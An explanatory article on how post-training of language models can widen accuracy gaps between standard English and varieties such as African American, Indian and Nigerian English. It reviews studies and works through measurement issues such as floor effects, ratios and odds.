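# Why post-training can widen a language model's performance gaps between dialects, sociolects and registers

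## Base models, post-training and varieties of a language

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. They then turn the base model into an assistant through further stages called post-training. Most chatbot users only ever use the assistant, which can differ from the base model in how well it serves speakers of different kinds of English.

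*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in two varieties of English. One is African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and which papers also call AAVE or AAL. The other is standard American English. For example, someone asking in AAE for advice about going out on a tight budget might write "My boss says the budget been canceled this month" and mention a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The standard version would use "has been" and "keeps". Suppose a base model receives 100 such pairs and gives usable answers to 30 of the standard requests and 29 of the AAE ones, while the chat model developed from it gives usable answers to 80 and 65. Post-training has then improved results in both varieties, but the gap between them has grown from 1 request to 15.

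Those counts are invented, but *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports the same pattern in real models. The disparity between US, Indian and Nigerian English was about 1% before post-training and up to 17.1% after it.

### The training stages

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In base training it assigns a probability to each token given all the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

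$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability, so tokens the model found unlikely raise the loss more. The procedure doesn't specifically train the model to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then rambles about governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. A chat model from the Tülu 3 family names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. A base model's score on a question-answering test therefore depends on both what the model can work out and whether it happens to answer in the expected form.

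Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt *x* with an example answer *y*, and train on them with the same next-token loss. As Lambert explains, they normally mask the prompt, so that only the answer's tokens count:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here π (for "policy") is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Because of the masking, a demonstration with a prompt in AAE and an answer in standard English trains the model to understand AAE and to write standard English, but not to write AAE. If the prompts are all in standard English too, the model gets no practice at this stage in replying to prompts in any other variety. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used around 10,000 demonstrations, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used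 about a million, mostly written by other language models.

Preference tuning works with comparisons. Somebody looks at two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and developers train a reward model on many such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption (the Bradley-Terry model) is that the chance of preferring the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

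$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, typically the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So the scores rank answers to the same prompt, but training on these preferences does not determine how the score of an answer to an AAE prompt compares with the score of an answer to the standard English version.

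Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective just described and solve for the best possible policy, which turns out to be the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Turn that equation round and the reward becomes a function of the two policies, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels as soon as one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another. What is left is the implicit reward:

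$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model directly on chosen and rejected answers. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become three times as likely as it was under the reference model has an implicit reward of about 0.11, and one that has become half as likely has about −0.07. Because the ratio measures change, a reply can gain a lot and still be so rare that no user ever sees it. The log-ratio can therefore reveal effects of a training stage that the finished replies do not. Kou and colleagues use the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after a stage to compare the log-ratio, averaged per token, for two replies with the same content, one with "who keep dragging you" and one with "who keeps dragging you". They treat the result as a description of what the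 stage did and do not claim to have recovered the reward behind it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, applied it after preference tuning to tasks with results a program can verify, such as solving mathematics problems and following certain instructions. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add up all the primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. The check works the same way whichever variety the reply is in, but the variety of the question may well affect whether the model gets to 77.

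Real recipes are more complicated than this sequence. DeepSeek R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then combining their skills into one final model; Kimi K3 had nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten. Such a recipe may have no single "after SFT" checkpoint. Researchers who want to attribute a change to a particular stage therefore tend to work with open families such as OLMo and Tülu, whose developers publish the intermediate models.

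Lambert also offers an elicitation view of post-training, in which the base model already has most of the ability and post-training draws it out. On that view, training could open a gap without destroying any ability, by drawing out more of it for some users than for others. Lambert expects the view to hold mainly for lighter recipes, now that frontier developers spend so much computing power on reinforcement learning.

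### Dialect, sociolect, register and the standard

Linguists use "variety" for any distinguishable form of a language. A dialect, in the narrow sense, belongs to a region. For example, a speaker of Indian English might say "I am having a doubt about the second question" where a British or American speaker would say "I have a question about the second one". A sociolect belongs to a social group. The most important example in this literature is AAE, in which a speaker might say "My boss says the budget been canceled this month". The two categories overlap, since most dialects are both regional and social, and linguists often call AAE a dialect.

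A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation. Whether a sentence is formal is a separate matter from whether it is standard. In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Trudgill argues that "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is standard English, just very informal, while "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is rather formal but not standard, because of the northern English "were". (Trudgill calls formality "style" and keeps "register" for the vocabulary of a topic; Kou and colleagues use "register" for formality.) An experiment can easily confuse dialect with formality. If the AAE texts come from tweets and the standard texts come from exam questions, a lower score on the tweets could be due to dialect or to informality. Kou and colleagues guard against this by also writing each request in informal and in formal standard English.

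A standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. According to Trudgill, standard English developed from the speech of the group with the most power, wealth and prestige, without anyone formally choosing it, and dictionaries and grammar books gave it a fixed public form. He estimates that only about 12 to 15 per cent of the British population speak it natively, mostly people at the top of the social scale. The textbook chapter *Human Language and Language Science* adds that linguistics has no test for which variety is best. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) calls AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejects labels such as "broken English". "The budget been canceled" is therefore well-formed English with a different grammar, rather than a typing error that would excuse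 a model's mistake.

### The gap and its amplification

The gap *G* is the score *S* for the reference group, here users of standard English, minus the score for another group on the same model and task. Amplification *A* is the growth of the gap across a training stage:

$$G=S_{\text{ref}}-S_{\text{group}},\qquad A=G_{\text{after}}-G_{\text{before}}$$

The word applies only when *A* is positive. A negative value means that the gap shrank. With the invented counts from the opening case:

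| Usable answers per 100 requests | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 30 | 80 | +50 |
| AAE | 29 | 65 | +36 |
| Gap | 1 | 15 | +14 |

The amplification is 14 points, which is the difference between the two groups' gains. A gap can widen even when both groups improve. The AAE requests fail about as often as the standard ones on the base model (71 against 70) but 1.75 times as often on the chat model (35 against 20).

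A hundred requests per group is also too few. If the samples are independent, the standard error on that 14-point figure is about 9 points, so chance alone could produce it. A thousand requests per group would reduce the error to just under 3 points. Sending the same requests in matched pairs usually reduces it further, because a hard request is then hard for both groups.

### Four measures that come apart

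The example so far has used task accuracy, meaning whether the user got a correct or usable answer. Papers on dialect and language models also report three other things, and it is easy to mistake a result on one for a result on another.

Prediction cost is the loss per token on the user's own text, before the model has answered anything:

$$\ell(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

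Loss is measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 0.14, and at 2.5 nats about 0.08. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found a higher loss for AAE than for matched standard text in all nine base models tested. A higher loss does not by itself mean worse answers, because a model can assign a sentence low probability and still respond to it properly. Per-token averages also need care because they divide by the number of tokens, which can differ between spellings. In one of Yang's examples, "building" is a single token while "buildin'" splits into three.

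Another measure is convergence, the extent to which a reply takes on features of the user's variety. To measure it, Kou and colleagues count only words that the model did not copy from the request. If a chat model gave both users in the opening case excellent advice in standard English, its accuracy gap and its convergence towards AAE would both be zero. Kou and colleagues leave it to the speakers of each variety to judge whether that lack of convergence is a fault.

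Another kind of test measures what the model infers about the person who wrote a text, such as how intelligent they are or what job would suit them. Yang cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models can show covert prejudice against AAE while showing none openly. Such a model might still solve every maths problem an AAE speaker sends it, so equal accuracy across dialects is not evidence of equal judgements about their speakers, or vice versa.

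### The order of the work

Someone who suspects that post-training widened a gap should first measure the same task on the base model and the chat model, using the same prompts. They should then check whether the base model's scores are high enough to reveal a gap. If it scores 5 out of 100 for the reference group, the gap cannot be larger than 5 points, however low its score for the other variety. Researchers call this a floor effect, and it can make a model that is bad at the test look fair. Finally, they should repeat the comparison on other tasks and kinds of text, since the gap on a single benchmark may come from its topic or level of formality.

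It is only worth looking for the stage where the gap opened, and for its cause, after that. The team can do this by comparing successive checkpoints and examining the demonstrations, the preference data and the reward model. Working in this order saves money, because a team that rewrites its preference data to close a gap that opened during SFT may gain very little. After a repair, the team has to rerun the original comparison and test the model's general abilities and its answers to standard English users, because a gap can also close when the reference group's score falls.

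## Comparing dialect groups before and after post-training

Ryan, Held and Yang came across the problem by accident. In *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Ryan recalls that they asked models essentially the same question in American, Indian and Nigerian English and got answers of different quality. That made them curious about post-training. Earlier work on bias had mostly tested finished chat models, and such tests can't show whether post-training created the problem or the base model already had it. Ryan and colleagues gave the same test to base models and to the chat models developers had trained from them. Their procedure is still worth copying, with some changes.

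### The guessing games

The test material comes from transcribed conversations described in *MD3* (Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023). Pairs of speakers in the United States, Nigeria and India played guessing games over video calls with the cameras off. In the word game, which resembles Taboo, one player has to get the other to say a target word without using that word or any of five related ones. Players in all three countries drew from the same pool of targets. They could talk however they liked, but because they all had the same task, the transcripts are similar in topic and formality.

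In one Nigerian game, the describer has to get the guesser to say "science fiction" without using the words "future", "imaginary", "advancements", "time" or "travel". The describer asks which three classes a pupil can join on reaching SS1, a year of Nigerian secondary school, and the guesser lists commercial, science and art. The describer points to the middle one, then asks what you call a movie that is not real. When the guesser says "fiction", the describer says "join the two".

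Ryan and colleagues cut each transcript off just before the winning guess. The model read a short explanation of the game, then the transcript, and had to supply the target word. They left out games the players said they had failed, since it would be unfair to expect a model to find a word that a human partner could not. An answer was correct if it contained the target and none of the forbidden words. For example, "science fiction about time travel" would be marked wrong where "science fiction" was correct, because the longer answer includes a forbidden word. The model always picked its most probable next token and could write at most ten tokens.

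### The nine models

Ryan and colleagues tested two base models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, and seven models that various developers had trained from them:

| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | (Meta did not release it) | Llama 2 Chat |
| Llama 2 | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO |
| Mistral | Mistral SFT | Zephyr |
| Mistral | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling |

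Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr were trained on preferences with DPO, and Llama 2 Chat and Starling with reinforcement learning and a reward model. People supplied the preference judgements for Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 supplied them for the other three. Those three also have a checkpoint between the training stages, so comparing checkpoints can show which stage a change came from. Llama 2 Chat can only be compared with its base model.

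### What each stage did

The base models were bad at the game for everybody. Llama 2 found the word in about 5% of games and Mistral in about 8%, with hardly any difference between the three groups. SFT then produced large gains on the Mistral side, in percentage points:

| Training step | US gain | Nigerian gain | Indian gain | US–Nigerian gap | US–Indian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 1.3 to 10.3 | 0.98 to 15.0 |
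| Mistral to OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 1.3 to 9.7 | 0.98 to 16.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the model for all three groups, and the harm is that some gained less than others. Mistral SFT solved roughly three times as many of the Indian games as Mistral had, but the improvement for speakers of Indian English was about half that for US speakers. Undoing the fine-tuning would close the gap only by making the model worse for all three groups.

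Preference tuning changed much less. The largest gap that Ryan and colleagues report for any model is 17.1 points, so Starling's US–Indian gap can be at most 0.2 points wider than OpenChat's, and Zephyr's at most 2.1 points wider than Mistral SFT's. They suggest that preference tuning also widens the disparity, citing Zephyr's significant improvement on US English and Starling's largest drop, which was on Nigerian English and was not significant. This evidence is weak because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish a significant difference between the groups, especially when the US group probably had the most transcripts.

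Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, filtered the same dataset in much the same way and ended up with transcripts of 414 US, 257 Nigerian and 212 Indian games. If Ryan and colleagues had similar numbers, the standard error on the US–Indian gap after SFT was a little under 4 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The smaller differences are less certain. Mistral's starting gap of about 1 point could be anywhere from −3 to 5, and we can't really conclude from the data that Indian English did worse than Nigerian English.

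The pattern is also less general than it appears from the headline figure. Ryan and colleagues' statement that US English gained significantly more refers to the models built on Mistral. In an appendix, they also compare Yi-6B and Qwen1.5-7B, both from Chinese developers, with their chat versions. Yi's chat model, which had only SFT, gained 7.41 points on Indian English, 3.98 on US English and 2.39 on Nigerian English. They present this as similar to the main result, but by these figures the gap between US and Indian English shrank by about 3.4 points, while the gap between US and Nigerian English grew by about 1.6.

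Qwen's chat model at first seemed to do worse than its base model. Ryan and colleagues read its answers and found that it had started explaining each guess before giving it, so it ran out of its ten tokens before reaching the word. When they reran it with a limit of 100 tokens and the prompt format it had learned in training, it beat its base model and did best on US English. Anyone who repeats the experiment should read a sample of the wrong answers before trusting the scores, because a tight limit could by itself produce a dialect gap if one group's transcripts drew longer explanations.

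Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with the answers of people in seven countries. They found that post-training raised agreement with US respondents relative to agreement with respondents in Jordan, China and Nigeria.

### What released checkpoints leave open

The study used models that other people had trained, so it can show at which stage a change occurred but not which part of that stage caused it. Mistral SFT was trained on a dataset called UltraChat, and OpenChat on a mixture that included shared ChatGPT conversations and mathematics problems. The two models also differ in many other ways. Any of these differences could explain why the US–Indian gap is slightly larger in OpenChat, but given the standard errors, the difference in gap size may also be due to chance. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave experiments that change one part of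 the training at a time to later work.

*DiaLLM* (2026) is an example of the more controlled approach. It first gives a model extra next-token training on dialect text, then runs SFT from the resulting checkpoint in two ways, one with a general dataset and the other with answers that contain features of a particular dialect. Because the finished models share a starting point, it is much easier to trace a difference between them to the fine-tuning data. However, researchers have to do the training themselves, and their recipe may be simpler than the one a company uses for a product.

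The study also covers only one task, and guessing a word from a chat between two other people differs from answering a user's own question. The models are small ones from 2023, far less capable than those people use in late 2026. The speakers are also a narrow sample of their countries. Eisenstein and colleagues recruited all the Indian players in Hyderabad, and all were native Telugu speakers, so "Indian English" in the results means English as Telugu speakers in one city use it. The Nigerians were all native Yoruba speakers. The Americans came from the western states and included some speakers of AAE, so the reference group isn't made up purely of standard English speakers.

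### Natural or parallel transcripts

The most serious weakness is that the three sets of transcripts differ in content. In an example from the Stanford HAI article, Nigerian players described "chicken" as "what we use to eat our jollof rice" around Christmas, while American players described a fast food that comes in strips. A model that misses the Nigerian clue might not understand Nigerian English, or it might not know much about Nigerian Christmas dinners.

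A shared pool of targets only partly solves this. Eisenstein and colleagues removed names they thought people in some of the countries would not know, but they admit that some targets were still harder outside the US. Nigerian players skipped 23.7% of the word prompts, compared with 12.0% for Americans and 12.9% for Indians. Keeping only the solved games removes different games in each country, so the remaining sets can differ in their targets too. There may be little overlap. Only 11 of the 144 US–Indian pairs of conversations that Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein assembled for training shared a target word.

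This can distort a before-and-after comparison even though both models are tested on the same transcripts. Suppose the Indian games are harder for reasons that have nothing to do with dialect. The floor effect would hide this in the base model, but once training made the model good enough to solve the easier games, a gap would open that looked just like amplification.

One experiment gives some idea of how much the wording matters. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, took the US and Indian games from the same dataset and made an altered copy of each set. They added Indian English features to the US transcripts with Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites sentences by grammatical rules, and they had GPT-4 remove the dialect features from the Indian transcripts. Three chat models, without any further training, then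 guessed the missing word, with these percentages correct:

| Transcripts | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B Chat | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, original | 67.8 | 60.5 | 52.7 |
| US, Indian features added | 60.0 | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| Indian, original | 45.6 | 43.8 | 34.4 |
| Indian, dialect features removed | 45.8 | 45.8 | 39.7 |

Adding Indian features to the US games lowered the models' scores by 6.5 to 12.7 points. The clues and targets stayed the same, so the dialect wording does seem to hurt performance somewhat. But the gap between the original US and Indian sets was much larger, at 17 to 22 points, and removing the dialect features from the Indian games raised scores by only 0.2 to 5.3 points. Srirag and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that the models have trouble with the dialect. GPT-4 barely improved, though, and something other than grammar and vocabulary must account for a good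 part of the gap.

The Indian games averaged 6.8 turns and the US games 4.1, a difference Srirag and colleagues attribute to the US players' greater familiarity with the targets. Style of play may also matter. In a sample of GPT-4's mistakes, they found 16 Indian games but only 3 US games in which the describer had split the target into pieces and explained each one separately. One Indian player used idli, a breakfast food, as a clue for "Adele", presumably because the words sound a bit alike, and rewriting the grammar would not make that clue any easier.

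These numbers also need some caution because GPT-4 sometimes summarised a conversation instead of rewriting it, and Multi-VALUE sometimes produced nothing. Srirag and colleagues dropped these failures, so the altered sets contain fewer games than the originals. The experiment shows that content and wording both contribute to the gap in finished chat models. But it included no base models, so it can't show how much each contributed to the amplification that Ryan and colleagues found.

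A fully parallel test would use the same item in every variety and run it on every checkpoint. All versions of an item would have the same target, the same clues and about the same length, so a consistent difference in score would have to come from the wording. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a study of what models infer about speakers of AAE, uses both pairs with matching meanings and texts with different meanings. According to the paper, the matched pairs give more control, but both kinds are important because they capture different aspects of a model's attitudes.

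A parallel test leaves out most of what people do with their variety besides grammar. An American game translated into Nigerian English would still be about chicken strips, not jollof rice or SS1, so a model that fails Nigerian users because it doesn't understand such references could get full marks.

The translation can also be poor. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) took 260 tweets in AAE that already had standard English versions and had a language model write Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin versions. Two native speakers of Nigerian English checked the results. Even so, the paper notes that the dialect features reflect what a model has absorbed about these varieties. Such a test could easily overestimate how well language models handle them, because it leaves out whatever the models have never learned about how Nigerians write. Rewritten text can cause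 problems in training too. When Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein replaced natural pairs of conversations with artificially rewritten ones, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

Natural transcripts are better for finding out whether a chat model serves a group of users worse, because they include those users' own references and ways of explaining things. If there is a gap, the team needs parallel items, preferably written by speakers of the variety, to find out whether the dialect itself is responsible. Otherwise it might spend its budget on dialect training data when the gap comes from the model's failure to recognize references such as "ss1".

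## Checking whether the base model was level

The base models in Ryan and colleagues' study found the word in only 5% to 8% of games, wherever the players came from. Scores this low could be a floor effect, and many of the failures may have nothing to do with dialect. The similar scores therefore don't establish that the models handled dialects equally well before fine-tuning.

The word-game prompt specified a format and ended with the label "Secret Word:", but it contained no solved example, so a base model could easily continue the text without guessing.

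### Attempts and solutions

Accuracy is therefore the product of two things:

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{solve}\mid\text{attempt})$$

An attempt here is a reply in the right form, such as a single word or phrase offered as the target. Suppose a model solves half of the US games it attempts but only a third of the Indian ones. Before fine-tuning, it attempts 15% of the games from each country. Fine-tuning teaches it only the form of an answer, and it then attempts 90% of the games from each.

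| Invented example | Attempt rate | US accuracy | Indian accuracy | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5 points | 1.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 90% | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 1.5 |

The gap in points has grown sixfold, although the model's understanding of each group has not changed. The wider gap still matters to users, because the model they now depend on fails Indian speakers far more often than the other group. But the weakness comes from base training, so a team would not find its origin in the fine-tuning data.

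Dividing one accuracy by the other cancels the attempt rate, so a shared rise in attempts leaves the ratio where it was. This makes the ratio a quick test for the Mistral results. The base model scored about 8% with a US–Indian gap of about 1 point, which means roughly 8.5% and 7.5%. Adding the gains that Ryan and colleagues report gives:

| Model | US accuracy | Indian accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
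| Mistral | 8.5% | 7.5% | 1.1 |
| Mistral SFT | 37.8% | 22.7% | 1.7 |
| OpenChat | 44.8% | 27.8% | 1.6 |

If fine-tuning had only raised attempts equally, Mistral SFT would have solved about 33% of the Indian games, but it solved about 23%. So on these figures, either attempts rose more on the US games or the model became better at solving US games in particular. The evidence is weaker for Nigerian English, where the ratio rises from about 1.2 to 1.4 in Mistral SFT and 1.3 in OpenChat.

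A ratio of two small numbers is very unstable. With 414 US and 212 Indian games, the sizes assumed earlier for the standard errors, Mistral would have solved around 35 US games and 16 Indian ones. If it had missed five more Indian games, its ratio would have been 1.6. The 95% interval on the base ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.0, so the base model could easily have had the same relative disadvantage as the fine-tuned one.

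The growth in points is much more certain. The gap grew by about 14 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 23 even if we treat the two models' results as independent samples. Fine-tuning almost certainly widened the gap that users would notice, but we can't tell from the data whether it created a new weakness or exposed an old one.

The product formula also uses one solve rate per group, as if the model attempted hard and easy games equally often. A base model might produce a proper guess only when the clues make the answer obvious, and solve those games for every group. Its ratio would start near 1 and rise once fine-tuning made it attempt harder games, even with no change in what it could solve. A rising ratio is therefore a reason to read the base model's answers and count its attempts, not proof that the training favoured US speakers.

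### Points, ratios and odds

Statisticians often use a third scale, the log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the gap on this scale is

$$G_{\text{odds}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds ratio. It suits a picture in which training adds the same amount of skill for both groups and each game has its own difficulty. Below are the example from above and two more invented ones, with the reference group's accuracy first:

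| Before training | After training | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% and 5% | 45% and 30% | 2.5 to 15 | 1.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 20% and 10% | 60% and 40% | 10 to 20 | 2.0 to 1.5 | 2.25 to 2.25 |
| 90% and 80% | 98% and 94% | 10 to 4 | 1.13 to 1.04 | 2.25 to 3.13 |

In the middle row, the gap doubles in points, shrinks as a ratio and stays the same in odds. In the bottom row, it shrinks in points and as a ratio but grows in odds, because the second group used to fail twice as often as the reference group and now fails three times as often. The ratio and the odds ratio are almost equal when scores are near zero and differ more as scores rise.

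Psychologists have argued about this for decades, since they too compare how much two groups change. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisit a 1978 article in which Geoff Loftus explained that rescaling the scores can remove a difference in change, as long as the groups don't swap places. Such a difference doesn't establish what happened to the underlying ability. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where this problem arises, and test accuracy has all of these features.

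The choice of scale does not affect whether a gap grew in one case, when the two groups start out exactly equal at some score above the floor. They are then equal on every scale, and a gap that appears later will appear on every scale too. This is why it matters so much whether the base model was level. If its measured gap is 1 point but the true gap could be 4, whether the gap grew may still depend on the scale.

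In the Mistral figures, at least, all three measures increase. The gap goes from 1 point to 15, the ratio from 1.1 to 1.7 and the odds ratio from 1.1 to 2.1. Points seem the most useful for product decisions, because they measure how many more users get a bad answer. The ratio is better for testing the shared-attempts explanation. A team should publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

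### Better tests of a base model

The easiest improvement is a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the question so that the base model has a pattern to continue. Ryan and colleagues included one solved example in a separate question-answering test but none in the word game. Prompting alone can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared DeepMind's model Gopher, prompted to hold a conversation, with a version fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue. In 1,400 ratings, people showed no significant preference between the two versions' replies. The solved examples should come from all the varieties in the test, or the prompt might help one group more than another.

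Another option is to test the base model without having it write anything. The tester computes the probability the model gives to each of several candidate answers and counts the most probable as its choice, so every item gets an answer. Ryan and colleagues did this for a multiple-choice reading test in nine languages, comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D.

The chat model has to take the same version of the test as the base model, because choosing from a list can produce a very different gap from answering an open question. When Srirag and colleagues let GPT-4 choose from a list of all the target words instead of producing its own, its US–Indian gap fell from 22 points to about 6, and Llama 3 70B Chat's fell from 17 to 11. Comparing a base model that chose from a list with a chat model that didn't could therefore make post-training seem to widen the gap when it hadn't.

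Repeated sampling helps with a different problem, which is that each model in the word game gave only its single most probable continuation. A base model that put 10% on the right word and 12% on some irrelevant phrase would have scored zero, but over 100 random draws it would produce the right word about ten times. The average share of correct draws is a better summary than whether any draw was correct, since a model with a 1% chance per draw has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 draws. Extra draws reduce only part of the uncertainty because they don't add new games or speakers.

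The tester should also find a task on which the base model is well above the floor. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite test questions in several dialects, leaving the answers as they were. These are the percentages correct on two of their tests, MMLU (exam questions with four options) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google):

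| Model | MMLU, standard | MMLU, AAE | BoolQ, standard | BoolQ, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.2 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 59.5 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 69.2 | 87.7 | 85.8 |

Gemma 2B scores 34% on MMLU, close to the floor of 25% that guessing gets on a four-option test. It looks like the fairest of the three models on MMLU, but scores this close to the floor are weak evidence of fairness, and on BoolQ it has the largest AAE gap.

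Pan and colleagues prefer to look only at questions a model answered correctly in standard English, because it can evidently answer those. By that measure, Gemma 2B gets 15.6% of these MMLU questions wrong when they are in AAE. I would be wary of using this measure to get around a floor effect.

When a model scores near chance, many of its correct answers are lucky guesses, so any rewording will make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Gemma 2B's overall score hardly changed, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, but the restricted measure counts only the losses.

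To claim that a base model was level, a team needs a confidence interval for the gap between groups. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will produce one whether or not the groups are equal. The team should decide beforehand how large a gap it would still call level, perhaps 2 points in either direction, and check that the whole interval falls within that range.

When accuracy is near the floor, this takes a lot of data. At 8% accuracy, a tester needs about 2,700 games per group to estimate the ratio to within about 20%. At 40%, about 350 are enough, so a better prompt may help more than thousands of extra transcripts. The whole dataset of Eisenstein and colleagues has only 3,689 games and 27 Indian speakers, and some of the games are a picture game that a text model can't play. Games by the same pair of players resemble each other, so the interval should come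 from resampling whole pairs, and it will probably be wider than the ones given here.

### The cost of predicting dialect text

Prediction loss avoids the floor problem, because measuring it doesn't require an answer from the model. By this measure, base models are clearly not level. For *The Dialect Tax*, Yang tested nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems, each in a standard and an AAE version. Loss was higher on the AAE versions by an average of about 0.56 nats per token, and the gap for individual models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. On average, then, the models typically gave the actual next token only about 57% as much probability in the AAE version as in the standard one.

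Part of this gap may come from memorization. The standard versions derive from public benchmarks, such as the maths test GSM8K, which could well be in the models' training data, while the AAE versions are rewrites. But memorized benchmarks can't explain the whole gap. Yang also used tweets that people had written in AAE and others had rewritten in standard English, and the AAE original still had the higher loss in 92% of those pairs.

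Yang then compared gradients. A document's gradient is the direction in which one training step on it would push the model's parameters. If a model treated dialect as a surface detail, versions of the same problem in two dialects should push the parameters in similar directions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.35 for these matched pairs and 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. Averaged over models and tasks, the matched pairs were 2.64 standard deviations below the unrelated ones.

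Yang concludes that the same content is harder for models to learn from in AAE than unrelated content in standard English. That seems too strong. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text gave a *z* of −2.58, and capitalizing every other letter gave −3.36, although the capitals slightly lowered the typical loss. Gradients evidently depend heavily on spelling and word forms. Gradient similarity also had almost no correlation with whether the model solved both versions of a problem (−0.013 over all nine models). Yang didn't train any models, so the experiment shows only what a training step would do at one moment, not what a model would eventually learn.

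The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could plausibly be causing the gap, because AAE needs slightly more tokens per word. Yang tested this by making nine models read the problems one character at a time, so that both varieties were split in the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This rules out token splitting during use as the main cause. However, the models had learned from ordinary tokens, and a model trained on characters from the start might behave differently. They were also chat models, not the base models from the loss experiment.

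Earlier work had already found that language models predict some groups' text less well than others'. Gopher's developers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, on tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had sorted into African American-aligned and white-aligned groups in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Perplexity was higher on the African American-aligned tweets at every model size. It fell at about the same rate for both groups as models grew, so the gap did not close.

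The tweets are not matched in content, however. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) explains that they were sorted by the census demographics of the poster's neighbourhood and by the words in the tweet. One African American-aligned example is entirely in capitals and has "FONE" for "phone", so dialect, spelling and informality are mixed together. That evaluation used bits per byte instead of loss per token, so the score does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the words. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) similarly uses bits per character and finds that dialect text generally takes more bits than matched standard text in German, Italian and Arabic as well.

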